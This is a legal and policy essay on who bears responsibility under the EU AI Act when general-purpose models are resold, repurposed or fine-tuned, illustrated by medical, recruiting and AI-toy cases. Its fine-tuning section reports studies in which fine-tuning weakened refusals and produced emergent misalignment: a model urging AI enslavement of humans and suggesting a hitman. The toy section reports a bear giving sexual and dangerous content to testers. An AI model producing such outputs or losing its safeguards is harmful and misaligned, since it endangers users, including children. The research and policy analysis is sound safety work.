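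The documentation for builders must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own obligations. An annex sets the minimum contents, such as the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of system it can go into, the usage policy, the licence, the maximum length of input and the type of training data. The annex does not mention known errors, so a developer that had noticed its model confusing weekly and daily doses could complete every item without disclosing the problem. The general requirement to explain limitations should still cover the error, but the software firm would have to rely on that broader wording, and it may never learn enough to ask about the error.

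Article 53 requires the developer to describe the model's intended tasks, but not to work out what customers will probably do with it. For a general-purpose model, the list of intended tasks could be very long or very vague. Developers of open-source models do not have to supply the documentation for builders if they publish the model's parameters and some basic information about it, and the model does not carry systemic risk.

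Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under the Act, systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights that can spread widely along the supply chain.

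But a systemic risk must also be specific to the model's most advanced capabilities, which excludes most ordinary harm. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, has chapters on transparency and copyright for all developers and one on safety and security for those whose models have systemic risk. The safety chapter requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer could assess all four thoroughly without considering whether its model ranks women's CVs below men's or gives patients the wrong dose.

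The Act therefore requires no one to predict which everyday but risky uses customers are likely to find for a general-purpose model. The developer of a very capable model has to look for catastrophic misuse, and the provider of a high-risk system has to look for everyday misuse of its own product.

### When somebody else becomes the provider

The Commission's consolidated text, AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, sets out three ways that someone in the supply chain other than the original provider can take over a provider's duties. They can put their own name on a high-risk system, although a contract may leave the duties with somebody else. They can substantially modify a high-risk system. Or they can change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. Separate rules decide when someone who retrains a model becomes the provider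 of the model itself.

Schnurr illustrates substantial modification with a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its human resources department reconfigures the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the vendor's original safety assessment did not anticipate these changes, the retailer probably becomes the provider. It is less clear whether smaller changes count as substantial, for instance when the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version and the rankings become noticeably more or less accurate.

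A change of purpose is what matters for general-purpose systems, and it requires no technical work. In another of his examples, a company licenses a chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the chat system a job description and a batch of CVs with a carefully written prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company has not altered the chat system, but has given it a high-risk purpose, so the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must do everything Article 9 requires.

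In this case the Act holds the right party responsible for predicting how the tool will be used. The company chose to use the model for recruitment, knows its customers and can watch them use the tool. But it cannot examine the model, and it can only learn whether the model marks down applicants who took a career break by testing it or being told.

Once a system's purpose changes, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, but it has to cooperate closely with the new provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026) spelled out what this cooperation can include. The original provider has to supply enough technical documentation for the new provider to check its own compliance, tell it about "known limitations and failure modes", and give it targeted access for testing. The regulation also made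 breaches punishable with the Act's middle tier of fines, up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

Telling the recruiting company about known failure modes is the specific warning that the Supreme Court of California found missing in the case of the asbestos broker. But the duty covers only known failure modes, so a provider that has never checked how its system treats career breaks has nothing to disclose about them. Rane's complaint that developers have little incentive to look hard applies here too, since a company that tests more has more to disclose.

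Sometimes the original provider does not know the failure modes either. Microsoft's Copilot runs on OpenAI's GPT models, so if the recruiting company had built on Copilot, Microsoft would have to cooperate, but OpenAI would know most about the model. Article 25(4) covers suppliers like OpenAI by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies part of it to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. In April 2026, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that negotiators wanted to extend cooperation duties to model developers, and the final regulation added "AI model" to the list of things a supplier might supply.

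The recruiting company has no contract with OpenAI, however, and may be unable to get one. A companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), proposes that information should follow existing contracts, so that OpenAI informs Microsoft and Microsoft informs the recruiting company. Schnurr would apply Article 25(4) only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider of a high-risk system about that system. Otherwise, he argues, the rules for high-risk systems would apply to every search engine or web service that an AI system calls.

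This is more workable than expecting a small company to sign agreements with suppliers it has never heard of. But Article 25(4) does not oblige Microsoft to obtain anything from OpenAI, so the chain would depend on each company's contracts, as Schnurr acknowledges. The proposal also suits large suppliers. CERRE's series received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, though they were not responsible for what he wrote.

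Article 25(4) is even odder when applied to open-weight models. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose model. On paper, a developer that lets anyone download its model must reach a written agreement with everyone who builds a recruiting tool on it, including people it has never dealt with. Schnurr's reading would avoid this absurd result by removing the duty, but anyone building on the model would then have only what the developer had chosen to publish.

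### Whether one sentence can end the duty to help

The original provider's duty to cooperate under Article 25(2) does not apply if that provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The Act does not specify where the provider must write this or whether it must do anything to make customers comply, so on a plain reading, one clear sentence in the terms of service is enough.

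The wording is also odd because it sets aside the whole paragraph, including the part that relieves the original provider of its role once somebody else takes over. Read literally, it means that a company that forbade high-risk uses would remain a provider of the recruiting tool, while one that said nothing would not. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have meant that, and the rest of the sentence refers only to the duty to cooperate, but a court may have to settle the question.

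A provider's exclusion of high-risk uses has to agree with everything else the provider publishes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as useful for nearly everything and does not consistently exclude those uses, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The system would then be high-risk from the start. An exclusion in the terms of service would not help a provider whose examples or marketing promoted the excluded uses.

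So a chat company whose terms prohibit recruitment, but whose website shows a manager using the product to sort CVs, could itself have all the duties of a high-risk provider. The exemption would be irrelevant, because the change-of-purpose rule covers only systems that were not already high-risk. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as creating a presumption against broadly marketed systems and thinks it may be hard to satisfy, since many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public sector decisions.

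The draft guidelines make foreseeability part of a system's intended purpose, although the Act's definitions keep the two separate. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) notes that foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of the intended purpose. But whether a foreseeable use counts as misuse depends on the provider's documentation. If two companies sell nearly identical chat systems and both know that some customers will use them to rank applicants, the company that consistently forbids this has foreseen a misuse and need not assess it, while the company that leaves the question open has a high-risk system.

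This gives every supplier a reason to forbid high-risk uses in all its documents, because it then no longer has to help anyone who goes ahead anyway. The supplier does have to give up advertising to employers, banks and schools, but it can still sell to them, and some of their staff will ignore the terms. A company that builds a recruiting tool in breach of those terms takes on all the provider's duties but has no right under Article 25(2) to learn about the failure modes. The company may deserve that, but the job applicants it ranks did not agree to the terms.

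It is unclear whether a supplier must enforce its own exclusion. Schnurr asks for guidance on what form such restrictions should take and whether they need technical safeguards. A company that runs the model on its own servers could probably detect a customer that submits CVs in batches of two hundred. He also notes that the Act does not appear to require the new provider to tell the original one about the change, and does not make clear whether the original provider must monitor for such changes. The original provider may therefore not know that it has a duty to help anyone.

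A developer that properly excludes high-risk uses still has some duties. Article 53 requires model developers to give documentation to builders, with no exemption for those that prohibit high-risk uses. Article 25(4) has no such exemption either, so a supplier that had properly excluded high-risk uses might still have to help if its product became a component of a high-risk system, though Schnurr calls this unclear. In the companion paper, Schnurr suggests that a supplier should be able to rule out high-risk uses, but that its declaration should not count if it has a contract concerning the high-risk system and its conduct shows that it knew of the use and accepted it. For example, the exclusion in the supplier's terms would not count if its account manager had helped write the recruiting company's prompts.

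That seems the best test available, and it would make sense for Article 25(2) as well. It is only a proposal, though, and the European Commission's draft is not binding either, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that the draft was more than three months late and that it was unclear when a final version would follow the consultation that ended in June. According to a footnote in the draft, separate guidelines on Article 25 will follow. Those would be the natural place to define "clearly specified", but they do not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

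### An office assistant that staff use on CVs

The recruiting company at least decided to build a recruiting tool. Schnurr varies the example with a company whose management never decided to use AI for hiring, but licensed a chat system as a general assistant for all its employees, including those in HR. HR staff still screen and rank applicants themselves, but they ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees.

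The company could easily have foreseen this, since it gave an assistant that summarises documents to people whose job includes reading hundreds of them. The chat system's supplier could have foreseen it too, at least in general terms. But who has a provider's duties depends on how the supplier presented the system and how a regulator interprets the staff's behaviour.

If the supplier marketed the assistant for all uses without exclusions, then under the draft guidelines the assistant would be high-risk and the supplier would be its provider. The company would be a deployer, with lighter duties such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system. If the supplier consistently excluded recruitment, the outcome would depend on how the company's staff used the assistant. A regulator could decide that their habits had changed its purpose, which would make the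 company a provider with a full set of risk management duties for a product it had only licensed. Or the regulator could decide that occasional summaries did not change the purpose, in which case nobody would have those duties.

The last outcome is plausible, and Schnurr thinks it unclear where the threshold lies. Summaries could also count as a preparatory task, which the Act allows a provider to treat as not high-risk. That exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, however, and comparing candidates' experience looks a lot like profiling. The company could not rely on a human making the final choice, because human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the draft guidelines.

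A low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers. Schnurr mentions a university whose teachers use a chat system to draft exam questions and model answers, then mark the students' work by hand. Requiring the university to carry out a full conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, would be excessive. But a high threshold would reward companies for not asking how their staff use AI. An applicant who lost a job because the assistant left her best qualification out of its summary would be harmed just as much as if a dedicated recruiting tool had left it out.

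The case also shows how much Article 25 depends on somebody making a decision. Schnurr asks for guidance on systems that gradually come to be used for high-risk work as staff habits develop. The problem is harder with AI agents that take up such tasks unprompted. An earlier CERRE (2025) paper argued more broadly that agents fit neither the Act's high-risk category nor its category for general-purpose models, and that the Act hardly considers platforms that host many models for others to use.

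### What regulators can enforce so far

Model developers came under enforcement first. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce their obligations on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reported in December in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The requests show that the Office now expects developers to have documentation ready and to follow the Code of Practice or comply in some other way. The Office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about Article 55.

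The Office also opened a reporting channel for downstream providers and tools for complaints and whistleblowers. The channel could be important because a software firm that cannot get adequate documentation from a developer can now take the problem to a regulator. But the firm first has to realise that something is missing, and it may be reluctant to report a supplier it cannot easily replace.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter also covers an open letter in which several civil society groups complain that the strictest obligations depend on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them. This is a fair criticism when applied to the duty to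 foresee, because a regulator that reads only what a developer chose to investigate will have trouble spotting what the developer left out.

Enforcement against companies that build on the models has barely begun. The July regulation postponed the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council blamed delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the high-risk standards by then, on quality management. Developers of general-purpose models have no official standards, and following the Code of Practice does not give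 them the legal presumption of compliance that a standard would.

Article 25 is among the rules that the regulation postponed. Until December 2027, the company with the recruiting tool has no duty under the Act to assess foreseeable misuse, and the original provider of the chat system has no duty under Article 25 to tell that company about failure modes. The Act was meant to make whoever chose the use responsible for predicting misuse, but in the meantime the only relevant duty is the one to inform under Article 53. It falls on the developer of the underlying model, which may not know that the tool exists.

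Supervision will remain divided after that. With some exceptions, the AI Office supervises systems such as ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the underlying model. National authorities will generally supervise a recruiting tool that another company builds on the same model, so the regulator investigating harm caused by the tool will be different from the one that holds the developer's evaluation results.

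The high-risk rules also exempt systems that were on the market before the cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launches a recruiting tool in November 2027 and leaves its design alone could sell it to private employers for years without assessing how they might misuse it. But the model's developer will probably retire the underlying model before long, and replacing it might count as a significant change.

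## Fine-tuning: when changing a model makes someone responsible for it

The software firm in the medical chain trained the developer's model further on textbooks and case notes, so the model that answers the clinic's patients is not quite the same as the one the developer tested. Under EU law, whether a change like this makes the firm responsible for the model itself is a separate question from what the firm's product is for. The European Commission's answer depends mostly on how much computing power the firm used, but researchers have shown that very small amounts can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

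### What fine-tuning does to a model

A language model contains billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text it is likely to produce next. The developer first sets them by training the model on a huge amount of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and tests the result.

A fine-tuner takes a finished model and a set of examples, each pairing a question with the answer the fine-tuner wants. For each example, a computer calculates the probability the model assigns to the wanted answer, then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise it. It often goes through the whole set only once or a few times. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) write this procedure as finding the change Δθ in the parameters θ that minimises the sum of −log p(answer | question; θ + Δθ) over all the examples.

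That sum doesn't cover questions that the examples leave out. The same parameters produce both the firm's dosing answers and the developer's refusals, so training on case notes about arthritis can also affect how the model replies to a patient who wants help forging a prescription.

A firm can fine-tune an open-weight model on its own machines. With a closed model, it uploads its examples, and the developer runs the training and gives the firm access to the result but not the parameters.

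### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi and colleagues tested how fine-tuning by a well-meaning customer affects a model's safety training. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo got the worst score on 5.5 percent of the requests before fine-tuning and 31.8 percent after one pass through Alpaca, a widely used public set of ordinary instructions and answers. Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat went from 0.3 to 16.1 percent, even though the researchers followed Meta's recommended settings. Safety got worse in all five combinations of model and harmless data they tested.

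Researchers suggest that a fine-tuned model may partly forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may work against its training to be harmless. Someone who deliberately removes the safety training can do so cheaply and much more thoroughly.

Those models are long out of date, but later research points the same way. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which 100 harmless examples could severely weaken a model's safety, and notes that a developer cannot screen out such examples as it could toxic ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which is closer to the clinic's situation, compares medical models with the general models they came from and finds no significant overall gain in safety from medical training. One family, UltraMedical, became consistently safer, while Meditron3,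 OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. So a firm can train a model on medicine without making it less safe, but good scores on clinical questions do not show that the model is still as safe as it was.

Developers can foresee this harm in general terms. The guide to Llama 2 recommended fine-tuning for custom products, and Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them. But nobody can tell from reading a set of case notes how fine-tuning on it will affect a model's refusals. The practical way to find out is to run a safety test before and after fine-tuning. The firm could do this, and so could a developer that runs the training on its own servers.

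### A narrow task with broad effects

Weaker refusals matter mainly when somebody asks for something harmful. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe a stranger effect, which they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new requests.

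The researchers then asked both the original GPT-4o and the fine-tuned version eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Another model judged the answers. The original never gave a misaligned answer, meaning one that endorsed or encouraged harm, but the fine-tuned version gave one 20 percent of the time. It asserted that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was fed up with their husband to consider a hitman. A fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50 percent of the time.

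The control experiments are the most useful for assigning responsibility. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intention the examples imply. If so, a firm that inspected only the code could not tell a harmless training set from a damaging one. Betley and colleagues also got misaligned answers after training a model on sequences of numbers, some with unpleasant associations, such as 666. That effect was strongest when the test questions were formatted like the training examples.

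Other researchers have since found the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about sport, at rates of up to 40 percent, and in open-weight models from several companies. In October 2026, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* tested three models fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sport, using 168 questions outside those subjects and eight answers to each. It reported misaligned answers at rates of 27, 35 and 27 percent.

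It is less clear what these rates measure. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this area, fine-tuned a model on harmless aesthetic preferences, and about 6 percent of its coherent answers (54 of 918) still counted as misaligned. That could mean that almost any fine-tuning carries some of this risk, as the paper concludes, or that an automated judge will always find a few bad answers. Betley and colleagues caution that their questions may not predict practical harm, and that most of the training data in this research is at least partly synthetic.

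*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a post on the Alignment Forum, offers another explanation. It reports that a judge rated the insecure-code model's answers much more likely to come from a human than GPT-4o's. It suggests that the fine-tuning damaged the training that kept the model from saying the kinds of things people say on the internet, rather than giving it bad intentions. If the fine-tuner only removed a filter, the ugly material came from the developer's own training data, and in a lawsuit the developer would find it harder to argue that somebody else had put it there.

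Before publication, the researchers asked AI safety specialists to rate how surprising various possible results would be. The specialists rated the actual results "highly surprising", according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. A court would therefore have had trouble finding a fine-tuner careless in 2024 for not foreseeing that training on bad code could affect a model's behavior on other subjects. By now, a firm that trains a model on flawed examples, perhaps to test its own security team, should know that the damage may spread this way, even if it cannot predict which subjects will be affected.

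### The one-third rule

The AI Act's preamble mentions that people may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models into new ones, but the Act does not specify when the person doing so becomes the provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

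If the developer trained its model with 3 × 10^25 operations, the line is a third of that, or 10^25. Fine-tuning by the software firm that used 10^21 operations, which would be a fairly ordinary job, would be 10,000 times below the line. That amount would not cross the line for any model that the Commission presumes to be general-purpose, because the presumption starts at 10^23 operations, and a third of that is still more than 30 times larger than 10^21.

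Developers often keep their training compute secret, so modifiers who cannot know or estimate it use a fallback threshold. This is a third of 10^25 if the original model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 otherwise. For the model in this example, the fallback would be about 3.3 × 10^24, which is a third of the threshold that applies to a firm that can find out the true figure. The software firm's compute is still more than 3,000 times below the fallback.

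The Commission says it made the line relative because a fixed one would be easier to cross with a large model than with a small one. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so modifying a large model takes more compute than modifying a small one with the same data. The relative rule therefore mostly measures how much data the modifier used compared with the developer. If the developer trained its model on 15 trillion words, a modifier would have to put about 5 trillion words through the model to cross the line. The 6,000 coding examples, even at 500 words each, would come to 3 million words.

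A modifier that crosses the threshold has to meet the duties of a model provider, but only for what it changed. It must document the modification, including the new training data, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary for that data, and appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. If the original model carried systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties in Article 55, even if it has never tested a model for systemic risks.

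### Whether compute tracks risk

The Commission gives several reasons for the rule. A modification that large probably changes the model in ways that regulators and downstream companies need to know about, and probably uses enough data to raise copyright questions. Where the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission believes that its developer "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large change will affect that risk, which justifies putting the duty on the modifier. The Commission also wants a measure that companies can calculate fairly easily, and concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. According to its question-and-answer page, the high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive burdens.

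The copyright reason is sound, because compute rises with the amount of data. The foreseeability reason is much weaker, because it assumes that a developer can foresee the effects of small modifications, or at least that these effects are small. The experiments suggest otherwise on both counts. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues knew of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might shift a model's behaviour, and doubted that anyone would develop one soon. They proposed measuring the change in behaviour directly, or testing which proxies, including compute, predict it. Their views do not bind the Commission.

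Compute may not track capabilities very well either. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites research on four ways to produce a model with the most advanced capabilities while staying under a training-compute threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model.

In principle, the Commission could treat a small but dangerous modification as a significant change, since the one-third line is only an indication. But its question-and-answer page says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it equates with crossing the one-third line. A software firm would reasonably conclude from this that it is not a model provider. It would still be the provider of its own product, and if that product is a medical device, it would have a full set of duties once the high-risk rules apply. The gap in responsibility is widest for products outside the high-risk categories, such as Qi and colleagues'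 example of a homework helper that no longer reliably refuses harmful requests.

California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that also used computing power to decide which fine-tuned models counted as new ones. Below that threshold, the original developer would have kept a duty to take reasonable care that fine-tuned versions of its model did not cause catastrophic harm. The bill therefore made someone responsible for small modifications, which the Commission's guidelines do not clearly do, but only for the largest models and the worst harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because he thought a law based on the size and cost of models could overlook smaller, specialised ones that were just as dangerous. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has since published a template liability bill for US states whose rules depend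 on what a model can do, whether the ability came from its original design or from later fine-tuning.

### Below the line

It is unclear who has to describe the firm's modified model to regulators and customers. The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle this for modifications under the threshold, and infers that the duty stays with the original provider. There may be an exception if the modifying firm sells the model under its own name. But the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider anything, so the provider could be responsible for documenting changes it doesn't know about.

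Orrick recommends that developers require customers by contract to report modifications, accept audits, limit what they change and cover any resulting fines. A large developer can insist on these terms, but one that releases an open-weight model mostly cannot, because it doesn't negotiate contracts with the people who download it. Imposing the terms could also make it lose its open-source exemption, which depends on letting anyone modify the model freely. The Commission does allow licences to include proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

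The guidelines also leave open whether several small modifications add up. Orrick advises firms to keep a running total in case they do.

Responsibility is even harder to assign when the firm uploads its data to the developer's servers for fine-tuning. According to a footnote in the guidelines, whether the developer or the customer is modifying the model depends on the case, and control over the parameters may be an important factor. The software firm never holds the parameters of a closed model, so the developer might count as the modifier. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), an earlier summary of the guidelines, explains that further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model. If a regulator treated the developer as the modifier, no amount of fine-tuning on the developer's servers would make the firm a model provider. The developer would be responsible for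 the fine-tuned model, even though it might have promised not to read the case notes used to train it.

### Who should answer for a modified model

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, expect that regulators will have to make the original developers reduce the risks from modification, for example by building in safeguards and restricting some kinds of change. The original developers are few and well resourced, while the people who modify their models are numerous, varied and spread around the world. Williams and colleagues also want voluntary guidance for both groups, and would impose direct duties on modifiers only where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

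Some safeguards are already available for closed models. Qi and colleagues found that mixing 500 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies from 31.8 to 19.7 percent, still well above the model's original 5.5 percent. A developer could also test every fine-tuned version before releasing it to the customer.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a developer is unlikely to predict or prevent every harmful modification, that a regulator may be unable to step in directly when the developer's safeguards fail, and that developers worried about liability might impose far more restrictions than they need to. The proposal is weakest for open-weight models, since a developer cannot supervise what people do with a copy on their own computers. Applied strictly, a duty to limit modification would prevent developers from releasing such models, at least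 the most capable ones. That may be the right policy for some of them, but regulators should decide it openly.

*The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, December 2025) proposes keeping the one-third compute threshold and adding a consequence scan, a short structured review in which the modifier considers what could go wrong. The scan borrows from a method engineers use to rank possible failures by severity, likelihood and detectability. If it showed major risks, the modifier would become the provider however little compute it had used. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually pass, while training on hate speech would not. The scan would also cover changes that involve no training, such as connecting a model to an atomic oversight agency's documents.

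This is a better test than compute alone, and Hacker and Holweg cite the research on narrow fine-tuning as a reason for it. But a scan of the data would miss some of the problems found in that research, because the Alpaca data and most of the number sequences looked harmless. The modifier would also be assessing its own changes, and would have an incentive to find no major risks.

Hacker and Holweg considered requiring full tests after every fine-tune but decided that this would burden small firms too much. The computing may be cheap, however. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) reports that for fine-tuning jobs like the ones it studied, a full audit of a claimed failure rate, which involves repeating the training, takes minutes to hours. Getting access to the data and the training procedure is harder. A firm already has both for its own model, so it seems reasonable to ask it to run a standard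 safety test before and after each fine-tune, even when the scan finds nothing. The firm would have to repeat the test whenever it retrained the model, because results for one version do not describe the next.

Hacker and Holweg's other suggestion may matter more in practice. The developer would keep an unmodified copy of the model and test it in general conditions, while the modifier would test its own version in the setting where people will use it. After the patient's overdose, an expert could put her question to both versions. If only the firm's version produced the advice to take a weekly tablet daily, the fault would probably lie in the fine-tuning. Hacker and Holweg would then generally clear the developer, unless it had failed to warn about a limitation it knew of. That exception would matter because developers now know that fine-tuning can weaken safety training.

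Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, treats fine-tuning as "capability reconfiguration" rather than just another way of using a model, because it changes the limits of the model's behaviour and the risks it carries. Liability would depend on who controls that change. The fine-tuner would have a duty of care throughout the process and separate liability for its data, and would have to disclose risks and keep records. An objective standard would decide which new capabilities it should have foreseen, so a firm could not avoid liability by saying that it had not thought about them.

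For an open-weight model this gives a clear answer, because the fine-tuner controls nearly everything that happens after the download. For a closed model, the customer chooses the data, and the developer controls the parameters, the training method and any final safety test. Each can prevent some failures, but neither can see the whole process. Control over the process also doesn't guarantee control over the result. The people who trained GPT-4o on insecure code chose every example, and the result still surprised them.

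## A talking toy and a hospital transcription tool: uses the developer had ruled out

A company can get into trouble with a general-purpose model without retraining it, by using it in ways its developer advised against. Developers publish these limits in their usage policies and model documentation. In two well-known cases, a talking teddy bear and a tool that writes up medical appointments, OpenAI had published its limits before anything went wrong, but other companies' products went beyond them. OpenAI could cut off the bear maker's access to its models, but not the medical tool maker's, because that company was almost certainly running its own copy.

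### An hour with a teddy bear

Kumma is a $99 stuffed bear from FoloToy, a Singapore company. A device inside it sends whatever a child says to an online language model and reads out the reply. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested Kumma and two other AI toys for its annual toy safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The testers asked the toys about dangerous objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

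In the short exchanges, all three toys tended to avoid questions about sex and drugs or refer the researcher to an adult. Kumma was less cautious and also said where to look for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. In the longer conversations its safeguards failed. When a researcher mentioned the word "kink", the bear explained it and asked about the user's preferences. In other conversations it gave explicit sexual advice and brought up sexual role-play between teachers and students, which the researchers had not mentioned. The other two toys did better, one of them partly because it retained almost nothing from one question to the next.

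Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. The toys' answers also varied between conversations, so the tests show what the bear could say but not how often it would say it.

Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless its owner picked another model on a web page. The sexual conversations and the advice on finding knives came from GPT-4o. But the most detailed dangerous advice, a step-by-step guide to lighting a match, came from a model made by the French company Mistral. A parent listening to the bear could not have told which company's model was answering.

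OpenAI knew about the weakness behind the worst replies, having stated publicly in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It did not allow children under 13 to use its models. It had also recently announced a partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie, so it had almost certainly considered that its models might be used in toys.

OpenAI could probably also see much of how its model was being used. It hosted GPT-4o, and a company that wants a model to play a character normally sends a description of that character with each request. If FoloToy did this, the text OpenAI received would have shown that the product was a teddy bear. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* reports that OpenAI said it monitors and enforces its rules for every developer who builds on its models. In this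 case, OpenAI acted only after PIRG reported what the bear was saying.

FoloToy knew it was selling a teddy bear, which settles most of the argument about what it should have foreseen. It also chose the default model. It gave no age range for the bear, Kumma, and, unlike some competitors, did not claim on its website to have robust safeguards. Frankfurt Kurnit's *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line* argues that generative AI is known to drift into harmful content, so a company that uses it cannot treat such drift as a surprise. In Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*, R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's research, says toy companies could easily have spotted many of the problems if they had looked harder.

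It is unknown whether FoloToy checked how the bear would behave at all. Cross adds that outsiders have practically no idea how companies test AI toys before selling them. PIRG bought the finished bear and talked to it for as long as a child might. Either company could have done this first.

It is less clear that OpenAI had forbidden the toy itself. When PIRG asked about products for children, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require companies to "keep minors safe" and not to expose them to sexual or violent content. It also confirmed that children under 13 may not use its models. PIRG reasonably asked why OpenAI then let other companies put those models into toys. Because the written rules restricted users' ages and content but did not clearly rule out toys, FoloToy could tell itself that a toy was acceptable as long as it avoided the prohibited content.

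### What the suspension achieved

Within days of PIRG's report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, a spokesperson told NPR (Michigan Public, 2025). FoloToy told *The Register* that it would temporarily stop selling the bear and carry out a safety audit, according to OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children*. The bear was back on sale by 28 November, Malay Mail (2025) reported.

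Accounts differ on which model it used by then. Futurism found two versions of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest model at the time, among the options on FoloToy's web page, and concluded that the suspension appeared to be over. AFP found that FoloToy's website named Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The suspension lasted about a week if Futurism was right, but if AFP was right, FoloToy had changed suppliers and the suspension did more to protect OpenAI than children.

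But in December PIRG reported that Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. In an announcement quoted by Futurism, FoloToy credited stronger content moderation and new child-safety rules. This suggests the company could have made the bear much safer before selling any. A plaintiff in a US federal court would have trouble using the changes as proof, because the rules of evidence generally bar using later repairs to show carelessness, so as not to discourage repairs.

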